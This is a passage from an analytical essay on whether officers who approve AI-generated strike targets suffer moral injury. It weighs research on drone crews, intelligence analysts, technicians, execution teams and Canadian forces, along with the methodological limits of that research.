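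Alexander borrows his final argument from the philosophy of moral luck, which concerns people whom we judge for things outside their control. Bernard Williams's example was a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and feels a special regret. Alexander adds the owner of a self-driving car who is riding in it when it kills a pedestrian, and who will probably feel responsible too. This seems right, but *The Psychology of Killing with Drones*, a Strategy Bridge review of a book on remote killing, cites the philosopher Pauline Shanks Kaurin's argument that moral injury should be distinguishable from moral luck, perfectionism and uncertainty. The car's owner could feel terrible for a month and recover without lasting harm, and so might an approver who learned of a mistake he had no means of catching.

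Alexander calls his case a theoretical exploration and compares it to the way engineers look for weaknesses in unbuilt structures. The only data he could find on new military technology and moral distress came from drone crews. He wrote about operators who launch autonomous weapons, but some of his argument fits approvers at least as well. An approver takes part in each killing separately, so he needs no philosophy of tools to connect himself with it. Alexander also points out that someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to choose who dies may be injured by using one. An approver with that belief could therefore be injured even if every name on the list were correct.

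Alexander's and Kirkpatrick's views are hard to apply to the same person at the same moment. Kirkpatrick thinks the operator suffers because he feels that he was not really in control, while Alexander thinks he suffers because he feels that he and the machine acted as one. If Alexander is right, approvers should say "I killed them" even about errors that only the software could have made, and giving the software more of the work should not reduce their guilt. Some of this guilt should also appear late. Alexander warns that people who felt detached at the time may reflect on what they did only years after leaving the service, so a survey of serving officers could miss it. If approvers consistently said that the machine did the killing, and still said so years later, that would count against his view.

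### Blame passed down the chain

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish offers a different reason for an approver's distress, which involves his superiors. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the term for a person who has limited control over an automated system but protects it by absorbing the blame when it fails.

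Her first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because their readings suggested it held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Even so, a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and newspapers blamed the operators.

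Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had handed control back to the pilots, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on that aircraft. Elish notes that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame when the handover goes wrong.

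Similar reasoning could apply to a targeting procedure. The Israeli military says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Suppose an officer relied on the blanket permission to adopt Lavender's list, and a strike killed the wrong man. The army's public account would imply that the procedure was sound and the officer was at fault for not following it, but he would remember his superiors telling him that he did not need to look at the raw intelligence.

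Elish expects crumple zones to appear soon after a highly publicised accident, when the operator had at least some sign that something was wrong. In her account, none formed around the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the error, and the story reached the public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause. Approvers in Gaza fit Elish's description only in part. They knew that the list contained errors, though not which names were wrong. But they have mostly stayed anonymous, and critics have directed most of their anger at the army and its software, so becoming a crumple zone is still mainly a risk for them.

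Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, which is separate from how an operator feels. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) likewise lists becoming a crumple zone and suffering moral injury as separate risks. Devitt's "cooked apples" are good soldiers whom the military has put in an impossible decision-making position. Society is likely to punish them, while the people who build and deploy the systems answer for little. This connects to moral injury through Jonathan Shay's original idea that the injury begins when a legitimate authority betrays what is right.

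The philosophers Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser, who both served in the US military, describe a burden that does not depend on an accident or a scandal. *The Moral Exploitation of Soldiers* (Robillard and Strawser 2016) is about young Americans who take on grave moral responsibilities for a society that pays little attention to its wars. *Outsourcing Duty* (Robillard and Strawser 2022), the book that grew out of this idea, defines moral exploitation as wrongfully making a person or group shoulder too much moral weight. Neither man is an opponent of the machines. Riesen built his case for autonomous weapons on Strawser's defence of drones, and Robillard's publications on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, include an article arguing that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

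Robillard and Strawser's account has to change somewhat to fit Israel, which conscripts most of its soldiers. They recommend a return to citizen-soldiers as one remedy, but Israeli intelligence officers are often citizen-soldiers already. The same unfairness can still occur inside an army. In Gaza, someone senior decided how low Lavender's threshold could go and how many civilians could die with a junior militant, and the officers below had to apply those decisions to one man after another. A conscientious officer would be the easiest to exploit, because he would take each signature seriously.

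Wronging an approver is still different from injuring him. In *Filling the Ranks*, Parry and Easton (2023) imagine an armed force that fights entirely by remote control and gives its members a safe drug that prevents all distress. They think that recruiting disadvantaged young people into it would still be objectionable, because it would expose them to the risk of doing serious wrong. They also ask readers to imagine waking up with no memory of the night before, knowing only that they were either the victim or the perpetrator of an assault. Unless the victim's injuries were too severe, Parry and Easton would rather learn that they had been the victim, even if the perpetrator had an excellent excuse. If they are right, an army that gets an officer to approve a wrongful strike has done something bad to him, even if nobody could blame him, he never loses any sleep, and a clinician finds nothing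 wrong with him.

A betrayal can cause moral injury only if the approver believes it happened, so this explanation implies a different pattern from the other two. Anger and a loss of trust in commanders or the state should be more prominent than guilt. They should begin when the officer learns, for example, how the army chose the threshold or how it now describes his job, rather than on the night of the strike. Official denials should make the injury worse, and a commander who publicly accepts responsibility should ease it. Officers who still trust their superiors should be largely unaffected, however many names they approved and however little time they had. A study that asked only about guilt could miss this injury, since an officer who feels betrayed may be sure that he was not at fault.

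## Does distance protect? The evidence from drone crews

No researcher has tested these predictions on approvers. The closest group with substantial research is drone crews, who also take part in killing from a safe room, often thousands of miles from the target. Campo (2015) describes how the pilot positions the aircraft and releases the weapon while the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target, along with a guiding laser if the weapon needs one. Both watch on screen until it hits. If physical distance protected people from the moral effects of killing, these crews should be doing well, and an approver who never sees the target should be doing better still.

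### Medical records and questionnaires

The best-known comparison was made in 2013 by Jean Otto, an epidemiologist, and Bryant Webber, an Air Force doctor. They examined data on 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011, and found no significant difference across 12 mental health outcomes (Psychiatric News, 2013). Otto had expected the drone pilots to do worse. She told the New York Times that drone pilots may stare at the same piece of ground for days and "witness the carnage", while other pilots get away as soon as they can (quoted in Kelly, *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*).

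The result is weaker than it sounds. *Eye in the sky*, a 2017 review by Wallace and Costello, gives the figures. Some 8.2% of the drone pilots and 6% of the other pilots had a recorded mental health outcome, a category that included counselling for relationship trouble. Only three drone pilots had a new diagnosis of PTSD, compared with 20 of the other pilots. The rates were 0.9 per 1,000 for drone pilots and 0.7 for the others (presumably per year, since three in 709 is more than four per 1,000). With so few cases, the margin of error for the drone pilots runs from 0.3 to 2.7, so their true rate could have been anywhere from half that of the other pilots to more than three times as high.

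The comparison group is also a problem. Pilots of manned aircraft who drop bombs usually do so from a great height, and many pilots never drop any. A similar result in two groups that both stay far from their victims is weak evidence on whether distance protects either of them. The comparison also left out sensor operators, who guide the weapon to its target.

Medical records also miss anyone who never sought help. The US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine tried to reach these people with anonymous questionnaires. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compared a 2012 survey of 1,094 operators with a 2010 survey of 670. Both surveys used a 45-item scale of general distress and a 17-item checklist of PTSD symptoms, on which a score of 50 out of 85 marked someone as high-risk. The share of operators with high distress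 fell from about 20% to 11%, and the share above the PTSD threshold fell from 5% to 1.6% (17 people). The comparable estimate for soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan was 12 to 17%.

Chappelle and colleagues also asked operators to name their main sources of occupational stress. Operators named short staffing, long hours, rotating shifts and extra administrative work, and nobody listed combat among the top stressors. This doesn't prove that killing by remote control doesn't trouble people, because the survey's opening page told operators that the results would help commanders relieve stressful working conditions. A sensible person who read that would report problems with working conditions, such as the shift schedule.

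The improvement between the two surveys is hard to interpret. Chappelle and colleagues suggest that Air Force reforms may have helped, such as placing psychologists with top secret clearances in the squadrons, adjusting workloads and making shift rotas more predictable. The survey also moved from paper forms that researchers handed out in person to a web link. Being in post for more than two years also predicted distress, and the share of respondents who had been fell from 64% in 2010 to 42% in 2012. However, the growth of shift work should have pushed distress up. Operators on evening or night shifts were about twice as likely to report high distress in 2012, and the share of respondents working such shifts rose from 43% in 2010 to 82% in 2012.

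Wallace and Costello put the rate of clinically significant PTSD symptoms in these American surveys at 2 to 5%. That is close to the 3.5% of American civilians who have PTSD in a given year and well below the 8.3% in the Australian armed forces. Part of the spread comes from different cutoff scores. The rate in one survey was 4.3% because the researchers counted moderate scores, from 37 upwards, as well as high ones.

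More recent estimates are scattered:

- Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, found that 6.15% of participants met the symptom criteria for PTSD. But the sample consisted of 715 people who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time, so a higher rate was to be expected.
- The US Air Force researchers behind *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* used clinical interviews as well as a checklist with 85 pilots and sensor operators. They found no current case of PTSD due to remote warfare.
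- Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a 2023 review, give 4 to 6% as the recent range for American drone pilots.

The study of 85 people is small, but it helps in choosing between these figures. If 6% of operators had PTSD, a random sample of that size would contain no cases only about once in 200 tries. If the true rate were 2%, that would happen nearly one time in five. So it is plausible either that the questionnaires pick up people whom a clinician would not diagnose, or that operators are less frank with a clinician than on an anonymous form.

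### Why low PTSD rates leave the question open

Almost none of this research measured moral injury. *Stress among UAV operators* (2014), an article in a military ethics journal, asked whether PTSD, existential crisis or moral injury was the right description of what troubled crews. Its search of a psychology database found only one published experiment on stress in drone pilots. Three years later, Wallace and Costello looked for studies of moral injury in drone operators and found none. *Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress* (2025) still measured work stress and burnout in Air Force drone personnel rather than moral injury.

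A PTSD checklist is a poor substitute for a measure of moral injury, because a PTSD diagnosis requires several kinds of symptoms at once. Norrholm and colleagues think that crews' trouble may consist largely of guilt and shame, in which case many would fall just short of the diagnosis. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* set out to add UK evidence to a mostly American literature, and its results fit this suggestion. According to Norrholm and colleagues, none of the 40 British crew members had probable PTSD, but 30% had symptoms below the threshold. Those symptoms might just as well be bad sleep and irritability from night shifts.

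In the 2012 survey, drone operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were about four times as likely to score above the PTSD threshold. Exhaustion alone could produce some of those symptoms. But longer hours also mean more time watching people die, as Chappelle and colleagues point out, so adjusting for hours could also remove part of the effect of killing.

Serving personnel also have reasons to hide symptoms. Aircrew fear that a diagnosis will ground them, and Wallace and Costello cite research in which soldiers were two to four times more likely to report symptoms anonymously than in a screening that identified them. This underreporting affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between drone pilots and other pilots, since both groups have a flying career to lose. Surveys of people still in the job also miss those who have left, who may be the ones who suffered most.

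Reviews can also introduce errors. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats moral injury as the core of drone operators' distress and reports that 8.2% of US Army operators developed PTSD within 24 months. Otto and Webber gave the same figure for all mental health outcomes, including relationship counselling, among Air Force drone pilots. If the review took its figure from them, it mislabelled a broader rate as a rate of PTSD. It also states that operators often fail to meet the exposure requirement for PTSD because nobody threatened them. Norrholm and colleagues disagree because crews watch their screens for work, and they describe a sensor operator whose diagnosis was confirmed by a clinical interview.

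A drone crew member referred to as Tom watched an important target for several weeks, then guided a missile into the man's house. Afterward, he saw a wounded person come out of the ruins carrying a toddler who was not moving. Tom had nightmares and intrusive memories. He also felt excessive guilt and avoided birthday parties and cookouts because children would be there. A checklist would classify him as having PTSD but would not measure the moral part of his distress.

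### The distance paradox

Between 2016 and 2018, Peter Lee, a British academic who studies the ethics of remote warfare, interviewed 90 people connected with the Royal Air Force's Reaper drones: 45 serving crew members, 21 former crew members and 24 spouses or partners.

Lee argues in *The Distance Paradox* that physical and psychological distance grew together until the Reaper. The First World War pilot James McCudden shot down an aircraft from about 100 yards and then watched it crash from thousands of feet above. By the Second World War, bomber crews were flying too high to see individuals, and one of them wrote that the "morale of the German citizen" was burning along with Cologne. A Reaper crew in Nevada or Lincolnshire is further from its target than any earlier airmen, but its camera at full magnification gives roughly the view that McCudden had at 100 yards. The crew may watch a man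 for weeks as he eats, prays and plays with his children, and they keep watching after the strike. One pilot described seeing a wife "fall to the floor and sob" when the body was brought to her.

Lee identifies three kinds of experience that might lead to moral injury:

- **Watching helplessly.** A pilot named Johnny was guarding a group of soldiers from the air when a bomb under a puddle blew up their vehicle.
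- **A breach of one's own norms.** Jake, a sensor operator, hated having taken life in a calculated way, and he also hated the fact that he seemed able to live with it.
- **Unintended harm.** Jamie, a mission intelligence coordinator, saw several civilians die in his first strike, on a Taliban vehicle full of explosives, and then watched for hours as the bodies were removed.

Jake's case bears on the debate over whether numbness is a relief or a loss. Renic and Schwarz would expect a man in his position to stop noticing. He did adapt, and this became one of the things that troubled him.

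Lee offers these cases as illustrations and says that too many complicating factors remain to confirm moral injury in any of them. Reactions also varied widely. Two interviewees had each reached a point where they could no longer kill a legitimate target. Another crew member felt "absolutely cold" during strikes, and a former operator named Ken missed the thrill. Lee warns against assuming that harm is inevitable or lasting. In a smaller set of interviews with ten Reaper operators, researchers did report moral injury, which participants linked to traumatic footage, poor psychological preparation and intense scrutiny. Because those researchers had set out to explore experiences of moral injury, their findings can't show how common it is.

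An American study tests the paradox more directly. Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown both fighters and drones, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators who had killed remotely. Of these, 94% reported some psychological response to their first strike. That figure includes pride and satisfaction, so it is not an injury rate. More than a fifth had both positive and negative emotions about the same event. The result does rule out the idea that killing through a screen feels like nothing, and none of the 111 thought the job was comparable to a video game.

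Campo also found that reactions were most common when friendly troops were in danger or civilians were harmed or nearly harmed. Extended tracking of the target before the strike made no appreciable difference, and neither did high-definition video. This is a problem for the distance paradox, because *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) defines the intimacy between a remote crew and its target as a product of image quality and watching time.

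Blair had flown gunships and Predator drones, and House had counselled drone crews. Their essay contains no statistics, but it suggests a way to resolve the conflict. They noticed that the better crews knew certain targets, the less traumatic the strike was. Crew members who watch a conscript or a reluctant fighter learn that he is much like them, while those who watch a man who tortures hostages learn why others want him stopped. If both happen, the effects could cancel out in an average like Campo's, and watching time would look irrelevant even though it affected people in opposite ways. Campo did not sort targets this way, so this remains a guess.

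The evidence on which crew members suffer most is also mixed. Campo found that sensor operators had more negative thoughts than pilots after a first kill. Norrholm and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Bufford and others in which sensor operators were more common in the psychologically healthy group and strike pilots were more common in the distressed one. They also cite a survey of 254 airmen by the former drone pilot Wayne Phelps, which found the most trauma among those who released weapons (73%), compared with 11% each for those who assisted and those who watched. These percentages add up to nearly 100, so they are probably shares of a total rather than rates of trauma within each job.

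### Measuring moral injury in crews

The most direct data come from *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, August 2026). RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft. The researchers gave about 370 active-duty drone personnel the Moral Injury Events Scale, and statistical analysis split the answers into three facets: witnessing wrongs, doing wrong oneself, and betrayal. They also asked how often each person had seen each of 16 kinds of remote combat event, and how much support they got from their peers and leaders.

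The researchers then ran 128 analyses, one for each combination of event, source of support and moral injury score (the three facets and an overall total). Remote combat exposure was about twice as strongly linked with moral injury as social support was. Events involving non-combatants and events that evoked a sense of responsibility stood out, and both were most strongly linked with the witnessing facet. Support from leaders mattered mainly for betrayal. It also changed the effect of events involving non-combatants, though sometimes in ways that didn't fit the idea that support reduces harm.

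This is an advance on counting PTSD cases, but the scale measures reported exposure rather than lasting harm. Part of the main finding is therefore close to true by definition, since someone who has watched civilians die will naturally report having witnessed something wrong. The link between unsupportive leaders and betrayal could run the other way, because a person who feels betrayed will rate his commanders as unsupportive. The 128 analyses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Colon Rivera and colleagues compared their share of significant results with the 5% expected by chance, but every analysis used the same few hundred people, so one unusual group of respondents could produce many significant results. They also say that those with the worst experiences may have already left.

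Despite these limits, the finding on non-combatants agrees with work that used other methods. In interviews, Campo found strong reactions to civilian harm, and Chappelle and colleagues found in 2019 that the number of events in which bystanders died predicted PTSD symptoms. The evidence for an effect of long watching or of guiding the weapon is less consistent.

### What an approver shares with a drone crew

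The features that researchers and crews blame for the distress apply to approvers very unevenly.

| Thought to injure drone crews | Evidence from crews | Does an approver share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long watching of the target | Prominent in Lee's interviews; no appreciable effect in Campo's | Mostly no. B. had about 20 seconds and a voice. An officer who had been listening to the families comes closer. |
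| Seeing the aftermath | Crews stay overhead after a strike; Tom's most distressing memories were of what he saw then | Not as part of the approval itself, though some learn the outcome later |
| Guiding the weapon | Mixed findings on whether pilots or sensor operators suffer more | No |
| Killing by day and going home at night | Common in crews' accounts; hard to separate from shift work | Only if he works near home |
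| Deaths of civilians | The most consistent finding, in surveys and interviews alike | Yes, sometimes with an estimate of the number in advance |

On the first three rows, most approvers look better protected than crews. The distance paradox depends on a camera that brings the target close, and an approver who works from a list has none. He is more like the wartime bomber crews than like Tom. If visual intimacy causes the harm, approvers should have fewer nightmares and less PTSD than drone crews. The officer who listened to families is the obvious exception, since sound may create intimacy too, but none of these studies separated the effect of hearing a target from that of seeing him.

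The row on going home needs qualifying, because the evidence doesn't show that the commute itself does moral harm. Balancing family life with war was among the main stressors in the 2010 Air Force survey, but it was missing from the 2012 list. Campo found that crew members in squadrons that did not usually socialise after a mission were more than three times as likely to report a negative emotional response to their first strike. They may have lacked time with people who had just done the same thing, and an approver could lack that too, even if he sleeps on the base.

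Findings about civilian deaths are the hardest to apply to people who approve machine-generated targets. A drone crew that kills a child will often see it, while an approver may know only that some share of the names he approved were wrong. Crews usually feel guilty about a particular strike, and the drone studies are no guide to guilt over an error rate. Not knowing which names were wrong might protect him, or it might leave him unable to rule out any of them.

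Crews also have protections that a hurried approver lacks. Blair and House argue that trauma falls when crews have enough information to judge the reasons for a strike and agree with them. Lee treats the time crews spend watching mainly as a burden, but it also makes that judgement possible. Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees, over a third of those he asked, said they had delayed or refused a strike because something did not feel right, and all 22 believed they had prevented unintended casualties. An approver with 20 seconds has little chance to save anyone this way, so he can't weigh such cases against the ones that went wrong.

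The pace of the work also differs. Months or even years can pass between a crew's strikes, whereas B. went through dozens of names a day. Another difference is that much of the crews' distress came from danger to their own side. In the cases that Campo examined in detail, five of the six missions that provoked a significant reaction involved casualties among friendly troops. An officer who approves the bombing of junior militants in their homes does not see comrades in danger on the screen. Norrholm and colleagues report that a perceived lack of meaning is one of the best predictors of distress in crews. A man who describes himself as a stamp would seem to be at risk of such distress, even far from the explosion.

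For these reasons, the crews' PTSD rates, whether 2% or 6%, are not estimates of how many approvers suffer. A US study may provide better evidence. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Secretary of Defense to study PTSD, moral injury and other conditions in drone and sensor operators and in the intelligence professionals who support them. If the researchers report separately on staff who only nominate or review targets, they could compare those staff with crews who fire.

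## Does a smaller role mean less guilt?

Many people contribute to a drone strike before the crew carries it out. The Nation's *The Side of Drone Warfare No One Is Talking About* describes the American drone programme as a pyramid of hundreds of people, so complex that almost nobody in it understands the whole. Analysts work out who is on the screen, others translate intercepted calls, and technicians only keep the signal running. An approver's job is closer to the analyst's than to the pilot's. If guilt were proportional to a person's part in a killing, analysts would feel less of it than crews, and technicians hardly any.

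### Analysts who say what is on the screen

US Air Force intelligence analysts watch live video from drones and other aircraft and tell crews and commanders what they see. They help find and follow targets and assess the damage after a strike. Other people fire the weapons, based on what the analysts report.

In 2011, Prince, Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 411 of these analysts (*Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout, Clinical Distress*, 2012). For comparison, they also surveyed 152 technicians who maintained the analysts' systems and 200 airmen in support and logistics jobs, all from the same bases as the analysts.

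| Share of each group with | Analysts | Technicians | Support airmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| High general distress | 16% | 8% | 3% or 7% (the survey report gives both) |
| High emotional exhaustion | 27% | 11% | 8% |
| A PTSD score above the threshold | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% |

The analysts clearly had more distress and exhaustion, while the technicians did not differ significantly from the support airmen. So the difference in distress and exhaustion depended on whether people looked at the war. PTSD scores were equally low in all three groups.

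The analysts' rates of distress and PTSD fell within the range that drone operators reported on the same two questionnaires in 2010 and 2012. The analysts, who did not guide weapons, were therefore about as distressed as people who did.

None of these findings measures guilt. Analysts blamed their stress mainly on long hours, short staffing and poor management, though they also named the daily switch between war and home. Those who had seen the most combat on screen were 3.5 times as likely to report severe symptoms of distress as those who had seen little, but the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 8.8. Sleeping four hours or less before work was associated with about a fourfold increase in distress. Only about 30% of the units' personnel replied.

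A later survey of the same kind of unit also points towards workload. *Sources of Stress and Psychological Health Outcomes* (2019) reports high distress in 19% of 1,717 active-duty analysts and 17% of 139 Air National Guard analysts, but only 5% of 173 reservists. If the reservists worked fewer hours, as many reservists do, that could explain the gap without any difference in role. The reservist rate is also imprecise, because 5% of 173 is only about nine people.

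Interviews give more direct evidence about guilt. In WGBH's *The Warfare May Be Remote But The Trauma Is Real* (2017), an Air Force doctor says of the analysts that "their job is to decide who on that battlefield gets blown up". Formally they advise and a commander decides, but the doctor, who looked after them, saw it differently. An analyst whom the Air Force identified only as Staff Sergeant Kimi had made one especially hard call a few years earlier. She got it right, but she could not stop thinking about how many people might have died if she had got it wrong. Her distress came from the weight of the decision and is hard to call guilt, since she had done nothing wrong.

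Her colleague Alicia had a different complaint. During the early fight against Islamic State, she felt she "wasn't getting enough of the story behind the strikes" and changed duties for a while. She wanted to know everything she could about what her unit was about to do. An approver who has 20 seconds per name knows far less than she did, though he may not want to know more.

The drone-crew studies left open whether it helps not to know which of one's judgements were wrong. It did not help at least one former imagery analyst, Heather Linebaugh. In an article published by Common Dreams (2013), she described "the guilt of always being a little unsure" whether she and her colleagues had correctly identified weapons and hostile people. She felt guilty because she might have made mistakes, without learning of a particular one. Her account is the closest in the American testimony to the position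 of an officer who knows that about one name in ten is wrong, but it comes from a single person who had become a public critic of the programme.

Bennet Miller did learn of a mistake. He was an Air Force analyst during the first Trump administration, and his account appears in the New York Times article *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a ‘Moral Injury’ Risk, Experts Say* (Philipps, 2025). His team followed an Afghan man whom the command requesting the mission had described as a leading Taliban financier. They watched him eat with his family and play with his children, and one morning, as he left his house, they were ordered to kill him. A week later the financier's name was back on the strike list, and Miller realised they had killed the wrong man. He said this kind of mistake happened twice more.

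Miller had neither chosen the man nor fired at him. He said he felt trapped in work he believed was wrong and could not refuse, and that the team "could no longer trust that the intelligence was good". He became suicidal, went into hospital in 2019, and left the Air Force on medical grounds. His lack of control, his loss of faith in the people who supplied the names, and the fact that he had seen the family could each help explain his distress. His case suggests that an analyst can be hurt at least as badly as many of the people who release the weapons.

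### The people behind the boat strikes

Philipps interviewed Miller for an article about the missile strikes that the Trump administration ordered in 2025 on boats it said were carrying drugs. Legal experts and some members of Congress called the strikes illegal. Nothing on the public record indicates that software proposed the boats as targets, so the strikes are relevant to small roles in killing but not directly to machine-generated targets.

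Hundreds of people may have had a part in the boat strikes. Philipps lists the teams that track boats by drone and satellite, the specialists who intercept calls, the linguists who translate them, and the analysts who sift the results for possible targets. "Targeters" then call for a strike on a specific boat. In a drone attack, a sensor operator aims the laser and a pilot launches the missile while a command team watches on large screens. The targeter's role is probably the closest to an approver's.

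The experts Philipps consulted consider everyone on that list to be at risk. Peter Kilner, a former infantry officer who taught ethics at the US military academy at West Point, said the danger might be greater than usual because remote strikes on unarmed people seemed to fall short of what the military has long considered moral and legal. These warnings were predictions, and when the article appeared in December 2025, no service member had publicly raised concerns, although groups offering independent legal advice said a small number had contacted them. That silence may not be reassuring, because in Kilner's experience troops often voice few doubts at the time and the feeling of being "tarnished" sets in much later.

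If he is right about the source of the danger, a person's judgement of the strike should matter more than how large a part they played in it. A linguist who thinks the boat strikes are murder could be worse off than a pilot who killed a man he had just seen firing at troops. Nobody has tested this, and the secrecy around the strikes makes a test unlikely soon.

The list also shows that people with small roles can still see the result clearly. After a strike, analysts study the footage to count the wounded and the dead, which may mean watching people die slowly. In the first of the boat strikes, two survivors clung to the wreckage for nearly an hour before a second missile killed them. An analyst who only counted casualties would have seen this more clearly than the linguist whose translation helped to pick out the boat.

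### A technician who felt partly responsible

Cian Westmoreland's part was smaller still, since he did not fly aircraft or choose targets. He served in the US Air Force from 2006 to 2010 and was sent to Kandahar in Afghanistan, where his unit built a relay station. He told Democracy Now! (2015) that the station received signals from about 250,000 square miles and sent them to the centre that ran air operations.

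Westmoreland nevertheless came to think that the strikes depended on him. In Al Jazeera's *Confessions of a former US Air Force drone technician*, he recalls realising that aircraft could not use the system unless he loaded the encryption each day, and he quotes a military saying, "No bombs without coms." The aircraft did depend on that task, but somebody else would have done it if he had refused. His reasoning would also make many other people responsible, including those who fuelled the generators. He might accept that. He compares people in the drone programme to the "paper pushers" who moved prisoners through the Nazi camps, and says many are unaware of their part in civilian deaths.

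His guilt built up over years. He told The Real News Network that he had already felt a conflict between his work and his religious belief that one should not kill. Then a mortar round landed near him and made him wonder what it was like to be on the receiving end. His boss also handed the technicians a headset to listen to the operation and told them, "we're killing bad guys now, boys". After he left the Air Force, he travelled through Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, saw places where people had been bombed or massacred, and gradually concluded that he was "partially responsible for all this". He drank heavily and had nightmares about killing children and trying to save them. He uses the term moral injury himself, describing it as the part where "the more you learn, the worse it gets". According to The Independent, he later came close to suicide and spent five days on a psychiatric ward.

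He had mostly learned totals. The Real News interviewer credited his unit with assisting 2,400 air support missions and more than 200 enemy kills, then said that this number included around 359 civilian deaths, according to the United Nations. Those figures don't fit together, since 359 is more than 200, and the UN count probably covers air strikes well beyond those his unit served. He had no way of matching a death to a day's work. An approver usually has a closer connection, because each approval is for one name or one house, even if he never finds out what happened there.

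Westmoreland is one man who chose to speak out, so his case can show that guilt is possible in such a job, but not that it is common. The technicians in the 2011 survey did similar work on bases in the United States, and they were about as distressed as airmen in ordinary support work. The survey did not ask about guilt, so a few of them could have felt as he did. Still, it is most likely that most technicians do not connect their equipment with particular deaths, and that Westmoreland did because someone handed him a headset and he then kept looking for answers.

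### Staff who carry out executions

American executions allow a neater comparison, because people in the same prison have different parts in the same death. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo, 2005) compares three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern states: the teams who carry out executions, the support teams who comfort the families of the victim and of the condemned prisoner, and guards who take no part.

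The study examined moral disengagement, the ways people switch off their moral standards to do something those standards would normally forbid. A person might tell himself that the killing serves society, that someone else is responsible, or that the victim is less than human. The execution teams went furthest in justifying executions, disowning responsibility and dehumanising the prisoner. The support teams rejected such thinking most firmly, and the uninvolved guards less firmly.

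Disengagement was strongest in the people who did the killing, but it did not rise steadily with involvement, since the support teams were more involved than the guards and less disengaged. People's tasks seem to have mattered more than how close they were to the execution. The study also suggests why guilt might not match the size of a person's role. People with the largest part have the most to justify to themselves, and they may do it so well that they feel less guilt than someone on the edge of the event who never needed a justification.

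The study measured these attitudes only once, so it can't show whether carrying out executions produces them or whether people who already hold them are more willing to join the team. It also measured a defence against guilt, not guilt itself.

An approver could use the same defences, some of them easily, since he too acts on a choice that someone or something else has made. But the execution team can point to a trial, a verdict and years of appeals, while an officer who adopted Lavender's list could point to a number between 1 and 100 and his superiors' word that the list was good enough. If he later stops believing them, he has less left to justify what he did.

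### Feeling responsible for a death

The largest body of data on how responsible people feel comes from Canada. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* (Easterbrook, Plouffe and colleagues, 2022) analysed a survey of 2,941 people who had been full-time members of the forces in 2002, many of whom had since left. Respondents completed the Moral Injury Events Scale, and those who had deployed abroad also reported which of eight stressful experiences they had been through.

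Of the eight, feeling responsible for the death of a Canadian or allied colleague was the most strongly linked with moral injury scores, though only about 7% of deployed personnel reported it. After adjustment for the other factors, its coefficient was 0.51, compared with 0.27 for facing a threat and being unable to respond because of the rules of engagement. Among all the factors, sexual trauma connected with military service had a larger coefficient, at 0.61, and emotional abuse in childhood had a slightly smaller one, at 0.48.

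About 31% of those who had deployed reported another experience that is closer to an approver's problem, difficulty telling combatants from non-combatants. Its coefficient was 0.52 on its own but fell to 0.19 after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis. Uncertainty about who is a civilian may therefore cause much of its harm in combination with other experiences, or it may simply be common among people who had other distressing experiences in war.

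The main finding needs care because the survey asked about responsibility for the death of an ally, while an approver usually worries about a stranger who should not have been a target. The direction of the link is also uncertain. A person who feels guilty about a deployment is more likely to look back and say he was responsible for a death, so felt responsibility could be a symptom of moral injury as well as a cause. Easterbrook and colleagues also acknowledge that the scale mixes what happened to people with how much it troubles them.

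The scores by rank are evidence against the idea that a larger role brings a larger burden. Senior officers, who presumably had the most authority over what happened, had the lowest scores, and junior non-commissioned personnel had the highest. But the gap was 0.39 among people who had deployed and 0.80 among people who never had, so most of it probably has little to do with who did what in combat. Easterbrook and colleagues suggest that differences in duties and power may explain it.

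Research on drone personnel is consistent with the Canadian result and concerns the relevant victims, bystanders. In the 2019 study of people who had watched traumatic events in real time, Chappelle and colleagues found that a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death predicted PTSD symptoms. Riesen, in his defence of autonomous weapons, had hoped that spreading responsibility over several people would protect each of them. Those who felt they shared responsibility still had more symptoms, though they may have fared worse if they had felt solely responsible. The findings of Colon Rivera and colleagues on drone personnel also support a link with felt responsibility.

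### Orders and advice in the laboratory

To learn what raises and lowers felt responsibility, it helps to look at the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar's research on people who hurt someone under orders. In *Obeying Orders Reduces Vicarious Brain Activation Towards Victims' Pain* (2020), Caspar and colleagues put volunteers in a brain scanner and had them give another person mildly painful electric shocks. In some rounds the volunteers chose whether to give the shock, and in others the experimenter ordered them to.

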